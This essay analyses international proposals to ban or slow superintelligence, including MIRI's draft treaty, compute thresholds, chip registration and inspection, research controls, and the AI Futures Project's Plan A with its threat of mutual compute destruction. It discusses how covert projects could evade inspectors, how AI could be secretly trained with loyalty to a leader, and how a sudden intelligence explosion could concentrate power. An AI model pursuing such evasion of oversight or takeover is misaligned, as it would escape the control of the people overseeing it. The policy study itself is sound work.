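Unlike the plans for a central project, which would slow AI by giving one organisation the right to build it, a worldwide ban would give that right to nobody, including the governments that enforce the ban. In October 2025, tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and other people signed a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". The statement left open who would enforce the prohibition.

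A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed an answer in fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Their main aim is to prevent that, and they think the ban might have to last decades.

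### What the draft bans

The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce it, so the draft limits the compute used in a run, measured in arithmetic operations.

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
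- Below 10²², anyone may train without permission.
- Further training of a model that already exists may use at most 10²³ operations.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The technical body that runs the agreement could exempt uses it considers safe, such as medical models and self-driving cars.

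People could keep using existing models, including those above the limit. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. A company that already owned one of the strongest models could keep selling it, while a new competitor could not legally train one as strong. Open-weight models would reduce this advantage, since anyone could still run the ones already published. But the draft does not require companies to share closed models, so the owners of the best ones would keep their advantage. To avoid this, governments would need another rule, such as requiring owners to sell access to everyone on equal terms.

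### Finding the chips and checking their use

Each country would have 120 days to find every chip cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s and bring it into a declared facility. It would give the technical body a register of these chips, update it every 90 days and wait for approval before moving any. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100, so finding the smallest clusters would take sales records, police work and whistleblowers.

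Inspectors would then check that nobody uses the chips for forbidden training. They could visit in person, install tamper-proof cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the work that operators declare. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables can prevent training while still letting finished models run. If inspectors could not tell what chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The agreement would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and its council could cap how many the world makes each year.

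A ban is easier to enforce if few companies make and own AI chips. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, suggests in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent chips remotely instead. He also wants chip manufacturing to stay concentrated. These measures would keep a ban feasible, whether or not governments ever adopted one. They would also make universities and small companies more dependent on the few large companies that rent out chips, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

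### Who would decide

The agreement's Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others. It would decide by consensus and appoint the head of the technical body for a four-year term, renewable once. Either member could veto the technical body's decisions. If delay would be dangerous, the head could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries could recommend amendments but would have no vote on them.

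An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It relied on a highly centralised international authority that did its own verification. The November draft leaves most of the verification to the leading states' intelligence agencies, so no international body would have its own spies, but it gives the American and Chinese governments powers over AI in other countries. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need the signatures of an American and a Chinese inspector, while French inspectors would have no say over a company in California.

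The consensus rule would also let either of the two leading governments block a search of a suspected secret site on its own territory, because inspectors would need the council's agreement. The other government would then have to rely on its own intelligence, defectors, and the threat of leaving the agreement or using force.

### Countries that break the rules or stay outside

Countries that refused to join could expect to get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If there was credible evidence that any country was working towards superintelligence or about to start, any member could take what the draft calls "protective actions". These include sabotaging systems by hacking, seizing chips and launching military strikes on data centres. Except in an emergency, sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first. Members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that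 followed the rules.

The rules forbid members from using such attacks to take territory or change a regime. An attacker must publicly state its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and the council reviews each attack afterwards. But a finding of misconduct would need consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, a protection smaller members would not have.

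Leaving would be hard too. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after it left, other countries could attack it if it worked towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the two powers to attract nearly all other states. That seems plausible, but most of those states would have to choose between accepting rules they cannot amend and going without new AI chips.

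### Controlling research

Better methods let developers train capable AI with fewer operations, so the draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train. The restrictions cover the design of more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training over many small sites. Countries would have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal.

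To verify this, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. A democracy could probably watch a few thousand specialists without changing much for anyone else, as it does with people who know how to build nuclear weapons, but it could not do this with millions. The number of people governments would have to watch depends on how much compute dangerous research needs, and a new approach to AI might need only a few people with ordinary computers.

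AI that does research makes this even harder. The draft lets people run existing models because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to help much in creating superintelligence. METR estimated in 2026 that AI was already speeding up AI research. Scher and colleagues' reasoning therefore implies that governments adopting the ban now might also have to monitor what people use existing models for. Software could show officials only the requests for help with AI research, but whoever controlled it could also have it flag requests for help organising a protest.

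An early ban needs less authority to enforce than a late one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few can run it afterwards, and Peter Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If governments acted only after someone had trained a catastrophically dangerous model, they would have to monitor even small clusters. However, winning support for a ban is harder before the danger is obvious.

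### The fear of a police state

Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett), who took part in the 2023 debate on pausing AI, expected a long ban to need far more authority than its supporters intended. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Such a ban might start as a short pause. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, announced in 2011, for example, became part of a complete phase-out. He also saw no way to strictly prove that a new AI system is safe, so a pause that required proof might never end.

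He argued that countries would be strongly tempted to break an AI ban. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, and a country that broke the ban could gain far more than a tax haven does. Breaking it would also become cheaper over time. He supposed that developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Even if a ban made hardware about ten times more expensive, falling prices could cancel the increase within a decade. Better methods often come from small experiments and published ideas, so stopping them would mean policing what people normally regard as free speech. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that only a global police state could plausibly sustain a ban for more than a few decades, and that the distrust and corruption it caused might outlast the ban.

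His figure for human-level AI equals the draft's upper limit. If he is right, the training limit alone would eventually fail, and the ban would depend on the research controls. He accepted that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state if one were clearly imminent, but he did not think the evidence in 2023 showed that one was.

The Intelligence Curse, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, uses the history of Marxism-Leninism to warn about temporary authority. In theory, the state would take all power after the revolution and then wither away, but in practice that power went to Stalin. Drago and Laine note that PauseAI, a group that wants a global body to approve AI training, concedes that centralising AI might increase the risk of a takeover. They expect governments to adopt such plans after an AI disaster, when people are most willing to grant new powers. They would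 rather prevent the disaster with better defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and rewriting insecure software.

The comparison with Stalin fits a central project better than a ban. A project that built superintelligence would control most of the economy, whereas officials enforcing a ban would have no superintelligence to use. Drago and Laine's alternative is also incomplete because, as Scher and colleagues reply, some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may stay much cheaper than any defence. Better defences would still be useful under a ban, because they would reduce the damage if enforcement failed.

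### Why enforcement may have to tighten

Suppose that the best AI took *C* operations to train when a ban began, and that a covert project can afford a fraction *f* of that. If the compute needed for the same capability halves every *h* months, it falls to *C* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* months. The covert project catches up when this equals *fC*, which happens after

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*f*) months.

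The eight-month halving time that Carlsmith uses comes from a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023, and later estimates vary widely. The newest, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), pools four estimates and implies a halving time of about 9 months, with a range from 4 to 20. It relies mainly on the compute needed to run a model, which may not fall at the same rate as the compute needed to train one. The fastest estimate comes from the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It finds that the training compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from 2023 to 2025, so *h* would be two or three months. That estimate may be too fast, because newer models are more likely to have trained on material similar to the tests. Relaxing some statistical assumptions could also change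 certain estimates almost tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

| Halving time *h* | Basis | Months to catch up with 10% of the compute | With 1% | With 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | MIRI team's fastest estimate | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| 4 months | Fast end of Tadepalli's range | 13 | 27 | 40 |
| 8 months | 2024 estimate | 27 | 53 | 80 |
| 9 months | Tadepalli's central estimate | 30 | 60 | 90 |
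| 20 months | Slow end of Tadepalli's range | 66 | 133 | 199 |

A covert project with a tenth of the leader's compute might therefore need seven months or five and a half years, and governments would have to design the rules without knowing which.

The largest cluster that inspectors can safely ignore would shrink at the same rate. If sixteen H100s are a safe limit on the first day, the limit has to fall to eight after *h* months and to a single chip after 4*h*, which is 32 months if *h* is 8 and eight months if *h* is 2. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if methods kept improving. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they want to restrict research instead. Governments that are less willing to search people's computers therefore have to exert more control over researchers.

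A covert project that had only caught up with the old frontier models would not yet have much of an advantage, because other people would still be using them. To match a system that would originally have taken ten times the leader's compute, a project with 10% of the leader's compute would need about 53 months at *h* = 8. It would then be alone in front, because everyone who obeyed the ban would have stopped advancing, whereas a project that pulls ahead in an ordinary race has competitors close behind it. Successful cheating therefore brings more power under a ban, which gives the enforcers a stronger reason to search everywhere.

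### Why a pause could slow the catch-up

The formula assumes that methods keep improving at the usual rate, but that rate comes from years when developers' training compute grew about fourfold annually. Some improvements save little compute in small training runs but a lot in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to such improvements. A small covert project would benefit less from them. In the extreme case where only the remaining 12% helped, an eight-month halving time would lengthen to about five and a half years.

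Researchers also need chips to find out which ideas work. A survey described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. A ban on large training runs could therefore slow research a good deal, even before officials began interviewing researchers.

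There are two reasons for caution. First, according to Epoch AI, much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, which a covert project could steal or produce with an existing model. Second, AI could do the research. Tadepalli models AI progress with no growth in the number of chips or human researchers, which is roughly the position of a covert project, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves, which nobody has measured well. If progress did keep accelerating, *h* would get shorter during the ban.

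### Replies to the objection

*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology. They regulate so much that banning one more research programme would add very little. The ban would also apply to governments themselves. It need not be very invasive today, because cutting-edge AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. The page accepts that a laptop might be enough in ten years if research on chips and methods continues.

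This is a good answer for the early years of a ban. Whether it holds later depends on the research controls, and Matthew Barnett and MIRI mainly disagree about how intrusive those would have to be. Barnett expected them to require a worldwide police force. Scher and colleagues think most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so cutting off funding and publication would achieve a lot. Both may be right about different periods, because law-abiding researchers would stop at once, but after twenty years a few determined people might be enough to undermine the ban.

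Scher and colleagues also present the ban as protection against concentrated power. Without one, they expect a private company, perhaps together with government agencies, to build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people to control it. A ban would prevent this more directly than rules about who may use the system. Its enforcers could seriously abuse their power by closing laboratories and harassing researchers, but they could not use superintelligence to replace an army or outwit a parliament.

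The governments enforcing the ban would be best placed to break it, because they would run the intelligence agencies that look for violations and because the draft allows less intrusive inspections at facilities that matter for national security. An American or Chinese leader could therefore hide a superintelligence project more easily than any company could. The ban's protection depends on the two governments being able to catch each other, and it would disappear if a single dominant state enforced the ban.

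### What happened with nuclear and chemical weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. It can report a violation, but only the UN Security Council and individual states can punish it. The treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and the same five have permanent seats on the Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids chemical weapons to all its members, and the United States finished destroying its declared stock in 2023. A ban on superintelligence would likewise apply to every member, but a few powerful states would control its enforcement, as they do under the nuclear treaty.

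The international inspectorates for nuclear and chemical weapons both became more powerful, but each kept to its own kind of weapon and neither became anything like a world government. The IAEA gained wider access to look for undeclared nuclear material in 1997, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from it. In 2018 members of the chemical weapons treaty let its inspectors name those responsible for attacks.

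National governments extended their authority further, to private research. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it is created, even by someone who has never worked for the government. Under a 1951 law, officials can forbid inventors to publish or use their own inventions, and they have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography. Until 1996, arms export rules also restricted civilian encryption. AI research is more like cryptography than like uranium, because it consists largely of ideas and code that civilians use every day. So the research controls are the part of a ban most likely to spread to other matters.

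Powerful states have also used weapons control for other ends. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections to spy on Iraq's military. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, and overthrew its government. The draft forbids attacks meant to change a regime, but its council could not condemn the United States without American consent.

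A ban may be harsher than even this record suggests. The nuclear treaty survived although India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, and enforcers who shared that belief could not tolerate even one failure. They would search harder and strike sooner than governments have over nuclear weapons. They would also have to search ever smaller sites, because the computing power needed for a given AI capability halves every eight months. Nuclear inspectors have never had to do this, since the material needed for a bomb doesn't fall at that rate.

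### Chips that need several signatures

In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a way to divide the power to pause AI. Manufacturers would build a secure component into every industrial AI chip, but consumer hardware would be exempt. The chip would keep running only if it received new signatures each week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies could not let one country's chips run while stopping another's. Buterin wanted the system to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical time.

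This removes the power to enforce selectively, which is one of the main dangers of the American bills and the MIRI draft. A president could not use the system to halt a critic's company and spare an ally's. Scher and colleagues mention a different option, in which American and Chinese officials could each permanently shut down the other's clusters. That would deter cheating, but a government could also use it to disarm its rival.

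Buterin's design leaves several problems unsolved:

- It does nothing about chips that already exist or that a state makes secretly without the component. Owners might also learn to bypass it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that ideal protection against capable states would take two to five years to develop.
- The chips would stop for everyone, including hospitals and companies that only run existing models. The cost might be so high that the signatories would hardly ever dare to use the switch, and any one of them could threaten to use it in order to win concessions on something else.
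- Somebody has to choose the three bodies, and a powerful state might gain influence over all of them.
- Research on paper and on consumer hardware could continue. If a covert project still had between 1% and 10% of the old frontier's compute, it would need 30 to 60 months to catch up at *h* = 9, which is longer than the pause. At *h* = 2 it would need only 7 to 13 months.

Requiring all three bodies to sign every week also risks shutting the chips down by accident. The bodies would have to produce 156 signatures a year, and if each signature had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going missing, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be about 14%. Accepting any two signatures would reduce that chance to below 0.1%, but two bodies could then keep the chips running over the objection of the third, and someone trying to seize power would have to win over only two.

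### Bans that expire

The MIRI draft has no end date. It provides for a review conference every three years, but changing the agreement requires the consent of both the United States and China. Either could therefore keep the ban in force after the danger had passed, perhaps because it benefited from the freeze. With a sunset clause, the ban would lapse unless both countries renewed it, so either could let it expire by declining to renew it.

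If the ban had a known expiry date, governments and companies could also prepare to race by stockpiling chips and planning large training runs for the day after it ended. Matthew Barnett feared that capabilities would jump almost overnight when a long pause ended, and that societies would keep extending the pause because they foresaw this. Replacing the ban with a speed limit would make the jump smaller, but the two countries would have to agree on the limit in advance.

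Legislatures could instead put an end date on the most dangerous enforcement powers and leave the ban in place. Experience with surveillance law suggests this helps a little. The part of the US Patriot Act that let officials demand business records was due to expire in 2005, but Congress kept extending it until 2020. In 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed how officials were using it, a renewal deadline pushed Congress to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. A deadline is therefore more likely to prompt a reform than to end a power, and it prompts reform only if someone has exposed the abuse.

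For AI, the obvious powers to limit in this way are those over researchers, such as compulsory interviews and tracking where they work. If a legislature let these powers lapse while the ban continued, AI methods would probably improve faster, and inspectors would have to search for smaller computing clusters to keep the ban equally effective.

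## Plan A for 2040, a slowdown meant to spread power

A ban on superintelligence might have to last for decades. Daniel Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, instead proposes a slowdown of about ten years, during which AI development would continue under inspection. The group's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed story like *AI 2027*, but is offered as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the story, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A.

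In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo described the other choices a president might have around 2028. Under Plan D, for "default", the companies race. Under Plan C, the United States uses its lead of a few months over China to proceed more cautiously. Plan B adds sabotage of Chinese AI. Plan S, for "shut it all down", forbids new models but lets people keep using the old ones. In his team's short stories about Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States won't let China verify American compliance with a deal.

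### The four principles

The first principle is to gain time. Governments forbid rapid intelligence explosions, so AI improves at roughly the pace of recent decades. In the mid-2030s they pause development once AI matches the top human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Without an intelligence explosion, AI that is a few months ahead is only modestly more capable.

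The second is total research transparency. Companies publish what happens at the data centres where they train frontier models, including the design of each model and the methods that shape its behaviour. Data centres that serve customers stay private, as do the finished models' weights. Kokotajlo compares this to the ingredients list on food. If a company trained its AI to favour the company, or a president secretly ordered AI that would obey him in a constitutional crisis, outsiders could find the evidence in the training records. Unlike an audit, this doesn't depend on a few auditors staying honest and competent.

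The third principle is to spread AI widely, so that companies in many countries have systems of similar strength. Kokotajlo expects this to follow mostly from the first two, since others can catch up with a leader that publishes its methods and can't race ahead. In the scenario, the American share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040. China's rises from 8% to 20%, and everyone else's from 12% to 45%.

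The fourth is to make progress reversible. If the deal breaks down, the two sides destroy the computers built since it began and go back to roughly the compute they had before. Otherwise a new race would start with ten or a hundred times as much compute and go faster than the one the deal had stopped. Destroying the chips wouldn't erase what people had learned from ten years of published research, though.

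### From the deal to the data centre

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, sets out the enforcement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

1. The United States and China take joint control of new chips. Few companies design AI chips and few factories make them, so the two governments can tell them to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check.
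2. They find the existing chips. Most are in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records lead to many of the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can enter the other's sites and install monitoring devices.
4. They set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it for both countries at the same time.

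The monitoring devices still need development, which Alexander thinks would take a year or two. According to 80,000 Hours, the first set of hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, and monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

Alexander calls the deal "trustless", meaning that it should work even if each side cheats whenever it can. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each government would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. It would also have to trust that the inspectors weren't there to spy. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, much of the core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule.

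None of this requires searching private homes. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, keep records and let inspectors in, and few people call that a police state. Like a ban, this works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of chips.

Alexander says that completely stopping improvements in chips and methods could require measures that seem authoritarian, which is one reason he wants the slowdown to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

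### Mutually assured compute destruction

The fourth principle requires a way to destroy computers without starting a war, and Kokotajlo suggests using two at once. Each country's new chips would need a regular code from the other country to keep running. Each country would also build its new data centres where the other could seize them, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Staff about to lose a site would probably destroy its chips themselves. Firing missiles at data centres outside Washington would be far more likely to start a world war.

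In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a rougher kind of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the project by hacking it or, if necessary, bombing its data centres. They thought the great powers were already in roughly this position. To keep it stable, they wanted clear warnings about escalation, data centres far from cities, and more openness about what happens inside them.

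Their proposal needs no treaty, but each government has to rely on spying to judge how close its rival is, and the one that hides its work best may escape sabotage. Under Plan A, both governments can read the research records. Under either plan, only states strong enough to threaten a project can stop it, and they would use that power against foreign dangers. So a president who used AI to take over at home without alarming any other country might never trigger a response.

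### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, sympathises with Plan A but thinks the threat may not be credible. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the growing stock of chips to dry wood piling up in a city trying to keep out fire. The scenario has about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 10,000 times as much in 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster.

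| Year the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 14 hours |

In 2033, a project with a two-week head start could finish before its rivals began. A failed Plan A could therefore concentrate power more suddenly than a race with no deal. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to try.

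Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects retaliation. Davidson points out that a government would be discouraged from destroying a cheat's data centres for the same reason, since it would lose its own in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. Nvidia managed to get export controls on its chips lifted, and the lobbying against such an attack would be far heavier.

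The threat is also less credible from China than from the United States. Each side keeps as many chips as it had before the deal in storage, safe from destruction. If the rest were destroyed, China's compute would fall from more than half of the American total to only a tenth. Both countries would lose a great deal of wealth, but the United States would improve its position relative to China.

Kokotajlo replies that destroying data centres should do serious economic harm to the countries that do it, because he doesn't want governments to do it over a tariff. He expects them to do it if the alternative frightens them more. Governments would handle lesser disputes through ordinary diplomacy. He accepts that a new American president might claim to have a safe route to superintelligence and go ahead, while other countries doubted the claim but hesitated to wreck their economies. He still prefers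 that outcome to today's race, because people would have had several years to study the systems.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval once they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also take a decision about war away from elected leaders and give great influence to whoever wrote the rules for detecting violations.

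Davidson would rather begin by halting the growth of compute and letting methods improve slowly. That would leave less compute for a cheat to use, and governments could add chips later if they needed to but would struggle to destroy chips that had become valuable. But better methods leak to covert projects more easily than chips do, and larger models that reason in readable language may be safer than small ones with more opaque methods. He isn't sure which approach is better overall.

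### What the missing chips could do

Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that if inspectors find 98.5% of the chips, a covert project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

The catch-up formula from the discussion of a worldwide ban gives a rough check. A project with 1.5% of the leader's compute can match a given capability once the compute required for it has halved about six times. That takes four years if each halving takes eight months, one year at the fastest estimate of two months, and ten years at the slowest estimate of 20 months.

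Those figures are for matching the best AI that existed when the slowdown began, which is easier than reaching an intelligence explosion. They also equate 1.5% of the world's chips with 1.5% of the leader's, although no company has all the world's chips. A covert project probably couldn't gather every missing chip, though. In the scenario, a covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric power station has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, out of 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

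The next table is based on three assumptions: the leading company did its research with a tenth of the world's chips, the covert project never gets more chips, and the required compute keeps halving every eight months. The last column adds the assumption that a dangerous system would originally have taken 100 times the leader's compute, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Covert project | Share of the leader's chips | Years to match the leader's old level | Years to the dangerous level |
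|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 chips, as in the scenario | 2.5% | 3.5 | 8 |
| All missing chips, about 3 million | 15% | 1.8 | 6.3 |

All four figures are below ten years. For the dangerous level to be a decade away, the halving time would have to be about ten months in the first row and almost thirteen in the second. Both are well within the range of published estimates, and Plan A would try to slow the improvement of methods. But the estimates are uncertain and "more than a decade" is an optimistic reading of them, so governments couldn't safely plan around it without a good estimate of the halving time.

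A cheat who reached the old frontier would also gain less under Plan A than under a ban, because the legal companies would have moved on by then and everyone could use their better systems. Kokotajlo's case rests on the claim that a small hidden project could not keep up with large open ones. He adds that anyone who thinks 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence in two years should expect today's giant data centres to do it within months, and should be even more worried about the current race. This is a sound argument against racing, but it doesn't help to choose between Plan A and a plan with far fewer chips.

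### Does open research help cheats?

A covert project could read everything the legal ones published. Davidson adds that companies could research methods too dangerous to use, and would have to publish those as well. Someone who broke the deal could then apply all the forbidden methods at once.

In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one critic wanted the opposite policy, under which only researchers with a security clearance would learn advanced methods. The United States and China would place officials in each other's laboratories, and anyone who passed on what they learned would be committing a serious crime. The critic feared that someone would otherwise publish a method so efficient that modest hardware could run superintelligence.

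Another participant asked what would happen if researchers found such a method under this secret system. The American and Chinese governments, the two organisations best able to misuse the method, would both know it even though the public did not. Each could then run superintelligence without telling anyone, including the other. The critic accepted that this would still be very bad, and valued secrecy mainly for the delay.

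The AI Futures Project replied that limits on what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, but it was open to such limits if politicians wanted them and found ways to reduce that harm. It proposes steering companies towards gains from more compute, which a small covert project can't copy. It concedes that a new type of AI, once discovered, would immediately be available to any covert project, and that nobody could undo this. Openness also reduces the reward for discovering a new type of AI, because the company that found it could not keep it to itself.

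### Plan S and dismantling the chip industry

The group says Plan S might even be better than Plan A. Its main worry is how long a shutdown can last. A new president might abandon the agreement, and if nobody had made progress on safety in the meantime, the world would be no safer than before. Alexander mentions the nuclear deal with Iran, which hardly lasted two years before the United States left. Plan A is designed to need less patience from politicians.

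A harsher version of Plan S would dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. Governments willing to adopt Plan A might be willing to do this too, and the group thinks it might be as good or better. The stock of chips, which Davidson compares to dry wood, would then stop growing. But a covert project with 100,000 chips might give its owner a real military or economic advantage if everybody else had given up the technology. Under Plan A, the same project would gain little because it would be competing with huge legal projects.

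### The two governments and everyone else

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and can see what the others are doing, but there is no world regulator. In practice, the American and Chinese governments set the ceiling and control the supply of chips. The scenario calls the group of participating countries the Consortium, and Alexander describes its other members as observers who don't really vote. They follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth.

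Kokotajlo expects countries with important AI companies or chip factories to take part from early on, but admits that his team is vague about how much power each would get. When Rodriguez doubted that Canadians would want foreign data centres that might be destroyed, Kokotajlo said that another country could host them. He thinks hosts could bargain for the right to inspect the sites, or even to own some of them. That would give a host such as Mongolia more influence over AI than it has today.

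The planned 45% share of compute matters more than a seat among the observers, because a country with its own frontier company doesn't depend on American or Chinese goodwill for access. But mutual destruction becomes harder as more countries catch up. In Davidson's example, Europe's data centres would presumably have to be divided between places the United States could reach and places China could reach. Neither country alone could then stop a European project, and China and Europe together might start an intelligence explosion that the United States could not prevent.

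Equal access also requires limits on growth. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years, even if both countries had the same AI. The scenario therefore has governments confine AI-driven industry to zones that foreign inspectors can monitor, and limit its growth to one doubling a year.

### Citizens and their own governments

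Rodriguez asked whether public research would be enough to stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. "Oh, I don't think it's enough," Kokotajlo answered. Public research would expose a loyalty that someone had secretly trained into an AI, but a government could openly train AI to obey its leader, and the research records would only confirm that it had. Courts and voters in the United States might respond, but Chinese citizens who read the same records would have no independent courts or competitive elections through which to object.

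The transparency rules also apply only to the training data centres. A government could run a well-understood, publicly documented model for surveillance at a site that serves customers, where the work stays private.

As further protections, Plan A would give citizens honest AI advisers that make good forecasts, and countries could agree not to train AI to be extremely persuasive. Kokotajlo suggests that instead of collecting people's data, a government could send an AI program to examine it where it is stored. The program would answer one question, such as whether someone is a terrorist, and then delete itself. That is better than a central database, but it only limits a government that can't choose its own questions, since a ruler could just as easily ask who is planning a protest.

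The reliable lie detectors that appear in the scenario in the mid-2030s raise similar problems. Voters use them to test politicians, which makes abuse harder. Kokotajlo says leaders could instead have used them to find potential whistleblowers. He would still allow them, because a ban might leave them in the hands of a secret government project. Many independent makers would at least give voters a detector they could trust.

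### Who ends the slowdown

In the scenario, governments agree around 2040 that AI is trustworthy enough to have the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Elected or appointed leaders still make policy, but an AI could refuse an order to launch missiles during a coup. Superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander says this timing serves the story and that the AI could take until 2100 if necessary.

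The pause can continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved the safety problem. Both countries have to raise the ceiling together, so either can block the change. The observers can't block it, and the public can do so only by changing its own government. A country that wants to end the slowdown early can also go ahead despite the other's refusal, betting that nobody will destroy the data centres.

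Kokotajlo worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. Open records would help, because rival companies would have a reason to point out flaws. Handing over control also poses a problem for the distribution of power, because it is the one step in the plan that may be impossible to reverse. By then, each country or company would also have decided what values its AI should have, and those decisions would last far longer than the governments that made them.

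### Why states might join

Kokotajlo puts the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5% to 20%, a range that includes his co-authors' separate guesses. Even if governments adopted it, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette.

China would gain access to American methods and avoid losing the race. Kokotajlo thinks its leaders probably don't worry much about losing control of AI yet and believe that time is on their side, so they may not want a deal until they see that they aren't catching up. American export controls could also get in the way, because smuggling may leave the Chinese government unable to locate all the chips in its own country and so unable to prove its honesty. Kokotajlo would either enforce the controls properly or drop them.

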